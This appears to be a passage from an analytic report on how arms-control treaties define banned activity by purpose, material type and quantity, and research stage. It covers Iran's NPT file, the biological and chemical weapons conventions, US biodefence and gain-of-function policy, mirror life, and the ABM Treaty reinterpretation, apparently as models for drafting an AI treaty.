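Latency and hedging can look identical from outside. Levite and Dalton estimate that Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but see little public evidence that it actively plans to. Some South Korean politicians, by contrast, openly call for "nuclear latency" as a route to weapons, which is actually hedging by Levite and Dalton's definitions.

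The narrow reading permits hedging until the state starts to build. The wide reading is also hard to apply to hedging, because Foster referred to the purpose of acquiring a device, and a hedging government's purpose is to have the option of acquiring one. Arguably, nobody develops an option they would never use, and a written plan for rapid assembly is good evidence of a weapons purpose, but a government can keep such a plan secret or never write it down. According to Levite and Dalton, a state that pursues the threshold is implicitly betting that it can get there "without unequivocally crossing the legal bounds" of the NPT. They consider a ban on threshold status infeasible. A paper published by NTI, an American non-profit, describes the danger as "safeguarded proliferation", in which a state builds everything under inspection and then decides to use it for weapons.

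Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, described his country's position in these terms in February 2024. In a television interview quoted by Levite and Dalton, he drew a comparison with a car, which needs a chassis, an engine and a gearbox. He said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, "but each one serves its own purpose".

### Iran's weaponisation file, 2002 to 2015

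Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. In August 2002 an exile group revealed undeclared nuclear sites in Iran, and the IAEA began to investigate. It found that Iran had failed to report, among other things, uranium imports, conversion and enrichment experiments, and the separation of a little plutonium. In September 2005 the agency's 35-member Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Board also cited an "absence of confidence" that the programme was exclusively peaceful. It reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and over the next four years the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions.

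These findings concerned nuclear material. The IAEA found it harder to pursue weaponisation, the work of turning that material into a usable explosive device, because much of this work involves no nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, said in 2005 that the IAEA had no all-embracing mandate "to look for every computer study on weaponization". By 2008 he was calling the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's programme the one major issue left. Iran replied that some of the documents were not authentic and that it had never worked on nuclear weapons. It also objected that answering in detail would expose secrets about its conventional forces and missiles.

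The IAEA set out its evidence in an annex to a November 2011 report. According to the annex, people and organisations linked to Iran's military had tried to buy dual-use equipment. The agency also reported that Iran had tried to produce undeclared nuclear material, obtained weapons information from a clandestine supply network, and worked on its own weapon design, including testing components. It acknowledged that some of these activities had civilian uses but considered others specific to nuclear weapons. It believed that Iran had run the activities as a structured programme until the end of 2003 and that some might have continued.

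If the whole annex was accurate, Iran probably breached Article II under the wide reading, and perhaps under the narrow one, depending on what the tested components were. The Board did not decide whether it had. Ten days after the report, it passed a resolution calling on Iran and the agency to intensify their dialogue. Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 achieved little, and Iran began to supply information on some of the questions only after a new agreement in November 2013.

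The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers required a final assessment of the matter, which Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, delivered on 2 December 2015. He concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisational structure "suitable for the coordination" of work relevant to a nuclear explosive, and that some activities took place later. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills, and the agency had no credible indications of any such work after 2009.

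That assessment is probably as clear a test of the two readings as a real case will provide. If Amano was right, Iran did not manufacture anything in the narrow sense, but its feasibility studies would still count as manufacture on the wide reading because their purpose was a bomb. On 15 December the Board noted Iran's cooperation and closed its consideration of the issue, again without ruling on whether Iran had violated Article II. The deal reduced the future need for such a ruling by naming specific weapon-related activities that Iran would not undertake.

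### The finding of June 2025

The file reopened after IAEA inspectors began finding man-made uranium particles in 2019 at places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Iran's explanations did not satisfy them. After the United States left the 2015 deal in 2018, Iran exceeded the deal's limits on enrichment and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The Board asked Iran for answers in a series of resolutions, and in November 2024 it asked Rafael Grossi, the director general since 2019, for a comprehensive report.

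Grossi produced the report on 31 May 2025. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) says the agency concluded that three sites had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment from the programme at a fourth site from 2009 to 2018. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the agency had not publicly connected the four sites before.

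On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that 19 members voted in favour, 11 abstained, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), bases the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities. The Board did not find that Iran was making a weapon or had ever made one. It mentioned the old programme and the highly enriched uranium only in the preamble, as matters of concern.

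The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. It found too that the agency could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful, which raised questions for the Security Council. The Board had reasoned similarly in 2005. This approach does not require proof of a government's purpose, since inspectors can record whether Iran answered a question, but it shifts much of the burden of proof to Iran. A state that has lost its records, or is telling the truth about sabotage, may be unable to meet that burden.

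Iran had responded nine days earlier in a note that the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran argued that the report contained no evidence of diversion to military purposes and that the Board had closed the historical questions in 2015. It dismissed much of the evidence as forgeries supplied by Israel and attributed the uranium particles to sabotage. It cited its NPT membership and a religious decree by the Supreme Leader against nuclear weapons as proof of its intentions. It also pointed out that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60 per cent and that the IAEA was monitoring its stockpile.

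The point about 60 per cent is correct on the text of the treaty, and it fits Foster's testimony that safeguarded enrichment is not in itself a violation. But Foster was speaking of enrichment "in connection with a peaceful nuclear program". Levite and Dalton observe that uranium enriched above 20 per cent has few legitimate peaceful uses, and the Board noted that no other state without nuclear weapons was producing highly enriched uranium. On the wide reading, these facts are evidence of purpose, though they are equally consistent with hedging or seeking leverage in negotiations.

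### The strikes, the war and the position since

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's vote, and the United States joined on 21 June. The attacks affected seven Iranian sites that held nuclear material. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the operation by saying that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. US officials, however, had consistently reported since 2007 that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued instead that a state which enriches to 60 per cent is "in essence a threshold nuclear weapon state". His argument is about how close Iran was to a weapon, and would apply whatever Iran intended.

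None of these claims would settle whether the strikes were lawful. Even a proven breach of Article II does not authorise other states to use force, because the UN Charter governs force separately. Mary Ellen O'Connell's *The Prohibition on the Use of Force for Arms Control*, published more than a decade before the strikes, argues that a state may use force if it is the victim of a significant armed attack or if the Security Council permits it, and that neither condition applied to Iran's nuclear programme. Governments that accept a right to strike first against an imminent attack would allow force in more cases, but they would still need to show that an attack was imminent, which is difficult when a state is merely hedging.

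The purpose test also appears in the rules that protect nuclear plants. A September 2025 IAEA report cites resolutions of the agency's General Conference that describe any armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" as a violation of international law. An attacker who believes that a plant serves a weapons programme can deny that its purpose is peaceful, and the resolutions do not specify who decides whether it is.

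The attacks also destroyed much of the evidence that any later judgement would depend on. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on terms for resuming inspections. Later that month Britain, France and Germany completed the process that restored the Security Council's earlier sanctions, although Iran, China and Russia dispute its validity. In November, after the Board demanded full information about the uranium stockpile, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

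On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a wider war. The IAEA then stopped almost all its remaining work in the country. In March Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Iran's foreign minister said the enriched uranium lay under rubble and there was no plan to recover it. Inspectors could not confirm either statement. In June Shafaq News cited an IAEA report estimating that the unverified uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

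Iran told the agency that month that it had cooperated fully on the old sites and that inspections could resume once the war ended. In its June 2026 resolution, the IAEA Board recalled its 2025 finding of non-compliance and demanded complete information on Iran's nuclear material and access to verify it. The Board made no new finding and did not say when it would send the Security Council its formal report on the 2025 one.

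Whether Iran has ever violated Article II remains undecided. The Congressional Research Service's update of 29 September 2026 says that Iran's safeguards failures appear to have violated Article III, but only that Iran "may" have violated Article II. The NPT has no procedure for determining a violation, and the Security Council has never declared Iran in violation. Levite and Dalton think that some governments, including Iran's, may now conclude that staying at the threshold is not enough and that they need nuclear weapons.

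## Purpose with type and quantity: the biological and chemical weapons conventions

The argument over Iran has lasted so long partly because nobody could prove what its programme was for. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 also judge activities by purpose, but they add conditions on the type and quantity of material a state holds, which outsiders have a better chance of checking. Lawyers call the combined rule the general purpose criterion.

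### How the two conventions word the rule

The biological and chemical weapons conventions ban dangerous materials except for accepted purposes. A complete ban was never realistic, because vaccine makers work with the germs they protect people against and chemical firms handle poisons in bulk.

Article I of the BWC bans parties from ever developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include preventing disease and protecting people. It separately bans weapons, equipment and delivery devices "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists 189 states parties on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

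The CWC puts its version of this test in its definition of chemical weapons. In the text published by the OPCW, which implements the convention, the definition covers every toxic chemical, and every precursor of one, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the type and amount of the chemical also fit the permitted purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work, such as industry, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; law enforcement; and military uses that do not rely on poisoning anyone, such as fuel.

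The CWC makes intention a separate condition, so a poison meant for a weapon counts as a chemical weapon even if the amount would suit a hospital. The BWC refers only to "justification", and the difference could matter. Suppose a government secretly keeps a weapons sample no larger than a vaccine laboratory would need. The BWC bans the sample if "justification" means the holder's real reason, but perhaps not if it means any reason that someone could offer. The first reading is surely better, since the stated aim in the BWC's preamble is "to exclude completely the possibility" of such agents being used as weapons, but the CWC's wording is less open to dispute.

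Both conventions also reverse the NPT's starting point. The NPT allows a state to do nuclear work unless it is for an explosive, whereas the CWC treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has an accepted purpose. Neither convention sets a formal burden of proof, but a state has a greater need to justify a stock of biological agents or toxic chemicals than a centrifuge.

### One toxin, three holders

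Toxins are poisons that living things make, and both conventions cover them. Suppose three institutions in one country hold the same toxin. One is developing a vaccine against it, another is testing gas masks and detectors for the army, and the third is a military unit that plans to load it into shells.

| Holder | Purpose | Type | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine developer | Medical, so permitted | Fits, because the vaccine is against this toxin | Fits if the stock matches what the work uses | Lawful |
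| Defence laboratory | Protective, so permitted | Fits if troops might plausibly face this toxin | Fits if the stock matches the planned tests | Lawful |
| Weapons unit | Hostile, so prohibited | Cannot rescue it | Cannot rescue it | Banned, however small the stock |

The purpose column would usually be enough if everyone told the truth, but the type and quantity columns help when a holder lies. Suppose the defence laboratory uses one unit of toxin a year and holds two hundred. Protective testing does not account for the surplus, so the laboratory has to explain it some other way, and an inspector does not need to know the defence minister's intentions. Type can also expose a false purpose. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* points out that law enforcement is a permitted purpose under the CWC, but that nobody could justify nerve gas as a means of capturing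 escaped prisoners.

A stock of the right size proves much less, because the weapons unit could keep its toxin in the defence laboratory's freezer, in an amount that suits the laboratory's tests, and a visitor would see nothing wrong. Quantity is even weaker evidence for living agents because they can multiply, so a government could hold a modest collection for years before expanding it.

### Agents that nobody has invented yet

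The criterion does not name agents, so it still applies when chemists or biologists make new ones. The BWC covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* says the CWC's broad definition is meant to cover "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" that no permitted purpose can justify. The CWC has schedules of named chemicals, but they guide inspection and do not limit the ban.

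The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon also covers precursors, meaning any chemical reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical, by whatever method. On its own, this would include ordinary industrial chemicals that are several steps away from a poison. Industry can use these chemicals legally because the definition exempts those intended for permitted purposes, as long as their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes.

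This criterion is the best model so far for drafters who want to cover unknown methods of developing a dangerous technology, as MIRI's drafters do with "materially advance toward". It can leave the methods unspecified because it defines the prohibited result and lists the acceptable reasons for work that goes partway towards it. It works less well where the legitimate and dangerous purposes require the same material in the same amount.

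### "Military preparations" to use chemical weapons

Article I(1)(c) of the CWC forbids parties to "engage in any military preparations to use chemical weapons". The ban is separate from those on making, holding and using the weapons, so an army can breach it without having any.

Earlier law had not prohibited such preparation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but many states joined with reservations that let them retaliate in kind. A fact sheet from The Trench (1997), a disarmament website, describes the result as a promise not to use the weapons first, which left states with a justification for arming and preparing. The CWC removed that justification by banning use "under any circumstances", including retaliation.

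Negotiators raised the idea of banning preparation in the 1925 talks and again in the 1980s. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, records two competing drafts from the later talks. The United States proposed a ban on "other activities in preparation for use", and Sweden proposed a ban on "any military preparations for use". Sweden, the main promoter of such a ban, worried that a party could destroy its stocks but keep its plans and trained units, then withdraw from the convention and quickly acquire a full chemical capability.

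Critics replied that the obligation would be hard to define, that states would interpret it differently and that verification was almost impossible. They also feared it could hinder legitimate defence, because protecting troops from gas can look like preparing to use it. When Bernauer wrote, the delegations had not discussed the matter in detail for some years. The ban nevertheless remained, in words close to Sweden's. A chairman's paper at the Conference on Disarmament near the end of the negotiations lists it among the basic obligations.

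The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* mentions planning, organisation and training for the purpose of using chemical weapons as activities the ban covers. It says that the negotiators added the ban to make a secret or breakout capability harder to build. Bernauer gives the example of chemical warfare units taking part in large offensive manoeuvres. A doctrine that assigned chemical strikes to particular units would presumably count as planning.

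The CWC treats munitions, and equipment for using them, as chemical weapons only if they are specifically designed for chemical use. The United States reads this definition to exclude artillery and aircraft that can also deliver ordinary weapons. But training a gun crew to fire chemical shells would probably be a military preparation, even if the gun was legal. The ban on preparation therefore covers some conduct that a ban on objects would miss.

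Article X expressly allows parties to research, develop, produce and use means of protection against chemical weapons. Soldiers who attack with gas need protection as much as soldiers who expect an attack, so a decontamination drill is consistent with attack or defense. Rehearsing the release of a chemical agent, however, makes sense only for an army that intends to release one. As with Salmond's test for criminal attempts, the clearest violations are acts that have no innocent explanation. A government that disguises its offensive planning as protective exercises may never commit such an act in public.

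The clause does avoid one problem in the ASI draft. It covers "any" military preparations, so nobody has to decide whether a training course materially advanced the state toward chemical war. Negotiators could be this strict because no civilian needs to practise chemical attacks. An equally strict clause on chemistry itself would have made no sense, because civilians do need chemistry.

### The missing word in the biological convention

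The BWC bans developing biological weapons but does not mention research, so it leaves the parties to decide where research ends and development begins. The same distinction also caused trouble in missile defence.

The omission of research is limited, because a research laboratory must still justify the types and quantities of agent it holds. The convention mainly leaves out work that involves no agent or delivery device. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* gives the example of computer simulations at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, which modelled the release of smallpox in a city. The simulations did not breach the convention, and they helped officials compare vaccination plans. But one of the scientists told the *Washington Post* that a simulation would be "a terrorist recipe" in the wrong hands.

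American officials have differed on which laboratory research is permitted. A 1969 memorandum from Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where it was needed to develop defences, and the United States later interpreted its duties under the convention in the same way. In 1989 the commander of the army's main infectious disease laboratory took a stricter view, telling a Senate committee that the convention prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. By the middle of the 2000s, Enemark writes, several US agencies were doing or planning work in those areas.

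A new biodefence centre was the most prominent of them. In 2004 its deputy director summarised its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse", which Enemark calls identical to a description of an offensive programme. In 2005 the State Department assessed that China maintained parts of an offensive programme, and warned in the same report that techniques in papers published by Chinese military scientists could have offensive applications. Enemark saw a double standard in this. The contrast at least illustrates how a state can apply a purpose test generously to itself, since it knows its own intentions and has to guess at those of others.

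### The biodefence projects disclosed in 2001

In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. In Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, contractors built copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading bacteria and tested them filled with harmless substitutes. Bacchus, in 1999 and 2000, examined whether terrorists could assemble a germ factory from commercial equipment without governments noticing. Jefferson, in 2001, concerned a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had already described. Enemark cautions that the three journalists who broke the story appear to be the only public source on the projects.

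The government defended all of this as protection. According to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, the Central Intelligence Agency feared that the Soviet bomb was for sale, tried and failed to buy one, and decided to build a model. Officials said the model lacked a fuse and other parts it would need to work. The White House spokesman called the effort "fully in accordance with the Biological Weapons Convention", and Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said agencies had consulted heavily with each other about the work.

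Enemark tests each project against the wording of Article I and finds Clear Vision the hardest to reconcile with it. The paragraph on agents allows those with a protective justification, but the paragraph on delivery devices has no such exception. It bans devices "designed" for hostile use, and design is a feature of the object. Enemark observes that a rifle is still designed to fire bullets even if someone intends to stir paint with it. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, supported this reading. He argued that if states could build delivery devices for defence, they could build every component of a weapon and call it defence.

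Some government lawyers had argued before the tests that there was no breach without offensive intent, while other officials replied that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". American criminal law may have encouraged the lawyers' view, because the federal statute on biological weapons, unlike the convention, exempts delivery systems held for protective purposes. This exemption might protect the contractors from prosecution in the United States, but a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty.

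The United States had also taken a position on the meaning of "designed" when it objected to another state's reservation to the convention. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports the US view that the ban covers items whose design indicates that they could have no other use, or that they were meant to be capable of the banned use. A copy of a germ bomblet seems to fit that description. The government's best answer is probably that the copy had no fuse, although the convention bans "equipment" as well as complete weapons.

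The case against Bacchus is weaker. The plant made only harmless bacteria, in small amounts, and finding out what terrorists could do is a plausible protective purpose. Enemark argues that the plant itself might count as banned equipment and calls the project's legality "at best questionable". But the paragraph he relies on covers equipment designed to *use* agents for hostile purposes, not to produce them.

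How to judge Jefferson depends almost entirely on its purpose. A vaccine-resistant strain looks like a type of agent with no peaceful use, but a laboratory would also need one to test whether soldiers' vaccinations would protect them against a strain already known to exist. The officials planned to make a gram or less. Enemark thinks the favourable reading is probably fairer, though he has some doubt about any military project of this kind.

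The convention gave other states little means of resolving these questions. It has no inspectorate, and although Article VI allows a party to complain to the Security Council, the United States has a veto there. Negotiators had spent years on a protocol to strengthen the convention, but earlier in 2001 the United States had rejected both the draft and the format of the talks (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*). Clarke denied that the secret projects had anything to do with the rejection, but she said that the protocol "would make it very hard to do biodefense". Foreign governments reacted mildly.

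Inspectors would have helped more with some of the projects than with others. If an inspector had seen the bomblet and described its design, the parties could have argued about the word "designed" using known facts. An inspector who saw a gram of resistant anthrax would have learned that the quantity was small, but would still have had to rely on the Americans' explanation of why they wanted it.

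### Defining risky research directly

The United States has also tried to regulate dangerous biology by describing the experiments themselves. The first influential attempt was *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a US National Research Council report usually called the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern", among them work that would make a vaccine ineffective or make a pathogen spread more easily. The committee wanted other scientists to review these experiments before they began, but did not propose banning them.

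This approach addresses a danger that the general purpose criterion largely misses. A well-meaning scientist who keeps a small stock for a medical purpose complies with the BWC, but may still publish something a terrorist can use, or start an outbreak by accident.

Current American policy is much stricter. A new oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that gives a biological agent more dangerous properties. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the order allowed 120 days to revise or replace the oversight policy. In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a replacement. The White House released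 one, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026.

The policy lists its own seven outcomes, most of which resemble those in the Fink report. It denies federal funding for work on biological agents if the work aims at, produces or carries "a substantial risk" of producing one of these outcomes, and could also have significant negative consequences for society. A project with a good purpose can therefore still be denied funding if the risk is substantial.

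A lower standard triggers review. If a project "could potentially result" in a listed outcome, a single national panel must examine it, and an agency may fund it only if the panel is satisfied that it will not become a banned project. Under the policy, an outcome has the potential to occur when experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood"; results that are technically possible but highly unlikely are excluded. The policy does not quantify "non-trivial" or "substantial", although the difference between them determines whether a project is subject to review or forbidden.

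Researchers must judge their own proposals and attest to the answer in writing. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose researchers answered no. If work unexpectedly turns into the banned kind, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report it can lose its current grants and up to five years of eligibility for new ones. Because the ban's boundary is imprecise, cautious scientists have good reason to avoid even work that only comes near it.

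Project Jefferson was plausibly lawful under the BWC because its purpose was protective and its quantity tiny, but under this test it would probably lose its funding today. Reducing the effectiveness of an immunisation is one of the seven outcomes, and the policy covers research that federal agencies conduct themselves. The project's defenders would have to rely on a footnote instructing officials to weigh the benefits of new medical countermeasures against the harm.

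The policy controls federal funding but does not make the research a crime, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would require legislation. Much like the BWC, it generally does not cover purely computational work.

It also replaced an approach based on a limited list of pathogens, which was easier to apply but missed anything unlisted. Many scientists think the policy now covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) supports "a robust oversight process" but said that shutting down some of the policy's broadly defined categories of research would impede the response to infectious disease. A Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has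 long wanted tighter control of such research, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Experts had complained of vague and overbroad wording when the executive order appeared, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and the complaint persisted after fourteen months of drafting.

### Mirror life and the work that might enable it

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Life on Earth uses mostly left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms, but none exists. In December 2024, nearly 40 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria, if made, would very likely pose unprecedented risks to people, animals, plants and ecosystems, partly because immune systems might fail to recognise them.

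There is fairly wide agreement against creating a finished mirror organism. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a statement from a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. A UNESCO bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The 2026 American policy names the creation of mirror organisms in a footnote to its first banned outcome.

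Scientists disagree about the steps toward a mirror organism. Science Focus describes two fields whose combined progress raises concern. In one, biologists make mirror-image molecules, which last longer in the body and may become useful drugs. In the other, they try to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Few people in either field want to make a mirror organism, so a purpose test would stop almost none of this work. Restrictions therefore have to depend on how far the research has gone or what it makes possible.

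Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, argues against stopping research early. In *Nature*, he calls a mirror organism "well beyond the reach of present-day science" (Zhu, 2025). His group has worked since 2016 on a much simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in cells, and expects to need years more. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He argues that if governments banned basic research because of such remote dangers, they would have to do the same across chemistry, physics and computer science.

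Zhu does propose that governments treat the first ordinary self-replicating cell built from biological components as a checkpoint at which to pause. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to regulate, and by then they would know more about detection and countermeasures.

His proposal depends on the ordinary cell coming well before the mirror cell. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that the scientists who raised the alarm describe more than one possible route, including converting a natural cell step by step. Zhu sees too little evidence that this could work. If he is wrong, researchers might never pass his checkpoint, or might pass it with little time left.

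Slides from a workshop at the US National Academies suggest a series of barriers instead, where society would stop at each one and decide whether the benefits justified going on to the next. The first barrier is making an ordinary, non-mirror ribosome from scratch. Stopping there would halt progress toward mirror life by that route, but would also give up the benefits of work that involves nothing mirror-image. Zhu would let researchers go much further before the first review.

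The American policy does not settle the matter, because it names the mirror organism but none of the steps toward making it. A laboratory working on a mirror ribosome is not trying to make a mirror organism, and most experts would now put the chance of its producing one close to zero. If officials judge each experiment only by what it is likely to produce, then on a plain reading of the policy neither this project nor the next one needs special review.

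## Judging by stage: research, development and testing

Zhu's proposed checkpoint for mirror-life research is a stage test, which leaves work unrestricted up to a set point. Arms control treaties usually set that point through their choice of verb. A ban on "manufacturing" a weapon allows more preparation than a ban on "developing" it, and a ban on research allows the least.

### From "manufacture" to "research"

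Nuclear treaties have banned work at all three stages. The NPT bans manufacture. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which 122 states adopted in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined, also bans development and testing. The African zone treaty also covers research. Under Article 3 of the *Pelindaba Treaty*, each party undertakes not to "conduct research on, develop, manufacture, stockpile or otherwise acquire" any nuclear explosive device, and not to seek help with such research. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and entered into force in 2009, according to the United Nations' *Treaty of Pelindaba*. The Federation of American Scientists' *African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty (Treaty of Pelindaba)* notes that the older zone treaties for Latin America and the South Pacific do not go this far.

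African states could accept a ban on research because it covers only nuclear explosive devices and leaves them free to research reactors, medical isotopes and nuclear physics. Some physics is relevant to both explosive devices and permitted work, so in a disputed case somebody would still have to ask what an experiment was for.

The TPNW does not define "develop". The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on development, production, manufacturing, and other acquisition* interprets the word as covering any activity intended to prepare for producing a weapon. On this reading, a party may not do weapons research, model a warhead on a computer, test key components or carry out sub-critical tests, which use conventional explosives to imitate parts of a nuclear explosion without starting an uncontrolled chain reaction. Test-launching missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads also counts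 as development, but building a submarine that could carry them does not in itself.

Much depends on the word "intended". The Monitor accepts that a party may make guidance systems that suit both nuclear and conventional missiles, unless it intends them for nuclear ones. It applies the same test to producing highly enriched uranium or plutonium. "Develop" covers more kinds of work than "manufacture", but an accuser still has to prove purpose, as under the NPT.

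A government accused of weapons research under the TPNW could also cite the African treaty in its defence. That treaty lists research and development separately, which suggests that "develop" alone does not include research, and the TPNW's negotiators could have copied this wording but did not. The Monitor is a civil-society project and its interpretation is not binding, so the question will probably remain unsettled until the parties take a position.

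| Treaty | Earliest work the text names | A bomb design that a state's own physicists produce on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Manufacture | Lawful on the narrow reading, a breach on the wide one if it is for a bomb |
| TPNW | Development | A breach on the Monitor's reading, but the text does not mention research |
| Pelindaba | Research | A breach |

### Where development began in the ABM Treaty

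Governments have argued longest over a stage test in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Both feared that if one side built a nationwide defence against long-range missiles, the other would build more missiles to overcome it. The treaty limited each side to two small defended areas, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one.

Article V applied well before deployment. Each party undertook "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. A state with a perfected mobile system could have spread it across its territory quickly, and a system in orbit would cover the whole country from the start. Fixed, land-based systems were easier to count and slower to build, so the parties could develop them and test them at agreed ranges, with no more than fifteen launchers.

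The treaty did not say where research ended and development began. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development started with field testing of a prototype or a "breadboard model", a rough working assembly built to try out a design. The Soviet negotiators had implicitly accepted this line, though nobody sought a formal agreement on it. The line was drawn there because neither country could verify what the other did indoors, as the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and each side relied mainly on satellites and other remote intelligence.

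American estimates of Soviet laser research later showed how little outsiders could tell about work inside a building. The Defense Department described a laser at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan as "believed capable of an antisatellite mission", perhaps in part because the building used so much electricity. American visitors allowed inside in July 1989 found a 20-kilowatt laser and a group of much weaker ones. The largest American weapon laser was about a hundred times as powerful, and the Pentagon thought even that one had a very limited ability to attack satellites. If the treaty had banned laser research, Washington might well have accused Moscow of a serious violation on evidence as weak as a building's electricity use.

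### The reinterpretation of 1985

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which its critics called Star Wars, studied lasers and particle beams that might destroy missiles from space. Under the treaty as both governments had applied it, scientists could work on such weapons in the laboratory but not test them in orbit.

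On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on a television talk show that the limits on development and testing did not apply to these new technologies. He relied on a study that Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had completed in two and a half weeks. Sofaer had consulted only one of the treaty's American negotiators, Paul Nitze.

Sofaer based his argument on Article II, which defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or their parts in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. He read the list as part of the definition, so that "ABM system" meant only the technology of 1972. On that reading, Article V's ban on space-based ABM systems did not cover a laser.

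Sofaer found support in Agreed Statement D, one of several interpretive statements that the negotiators attached to the treaty. It concerns "ABM systems based on other physical principles" that might be "created in the future", and makes limits on them subject to discussion and agreement between the parties. He inferred that creating such systems must be lawful. He also argued that the statement would be redundant if the treaty's articles already covered them.

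| Type of ABM system | Laboratory research | Field testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, land-based, 1972 technology | Allowed | Allowed at agreed ranges | Allowed within limits |
| Fixed, land-based, new technology | Allowed | Allowed at agreed ranges | Banned unless the parties agree |
| Space-based or mobile, new technology: traditional reading | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Space-based or mobile, new technology: Sofaer's reading | Allowed | Allowed | Banned unless the parties agree |

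The redundancy point was his best, but defenders of the traditional reading had reasonable answers to it. The negotiators settled Statement D before they had finished Article III, which limits deployment, so the statement was not redundant when they wrote it. Statement D also separates devices "capable of substituting for" an interceptor, launcher or radar from "adjuncts" that merely assist one, which the treaty did not limit. The reference to systems "created in the future" fits the traditional reading too, because that reading let each side develop new systems at fixed sites on land. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* describes work on land-based lasers as the exception to the treaty's ban on futuristic systems. The United States had a secret programme of that kind in 1971 and wanted to protect it.

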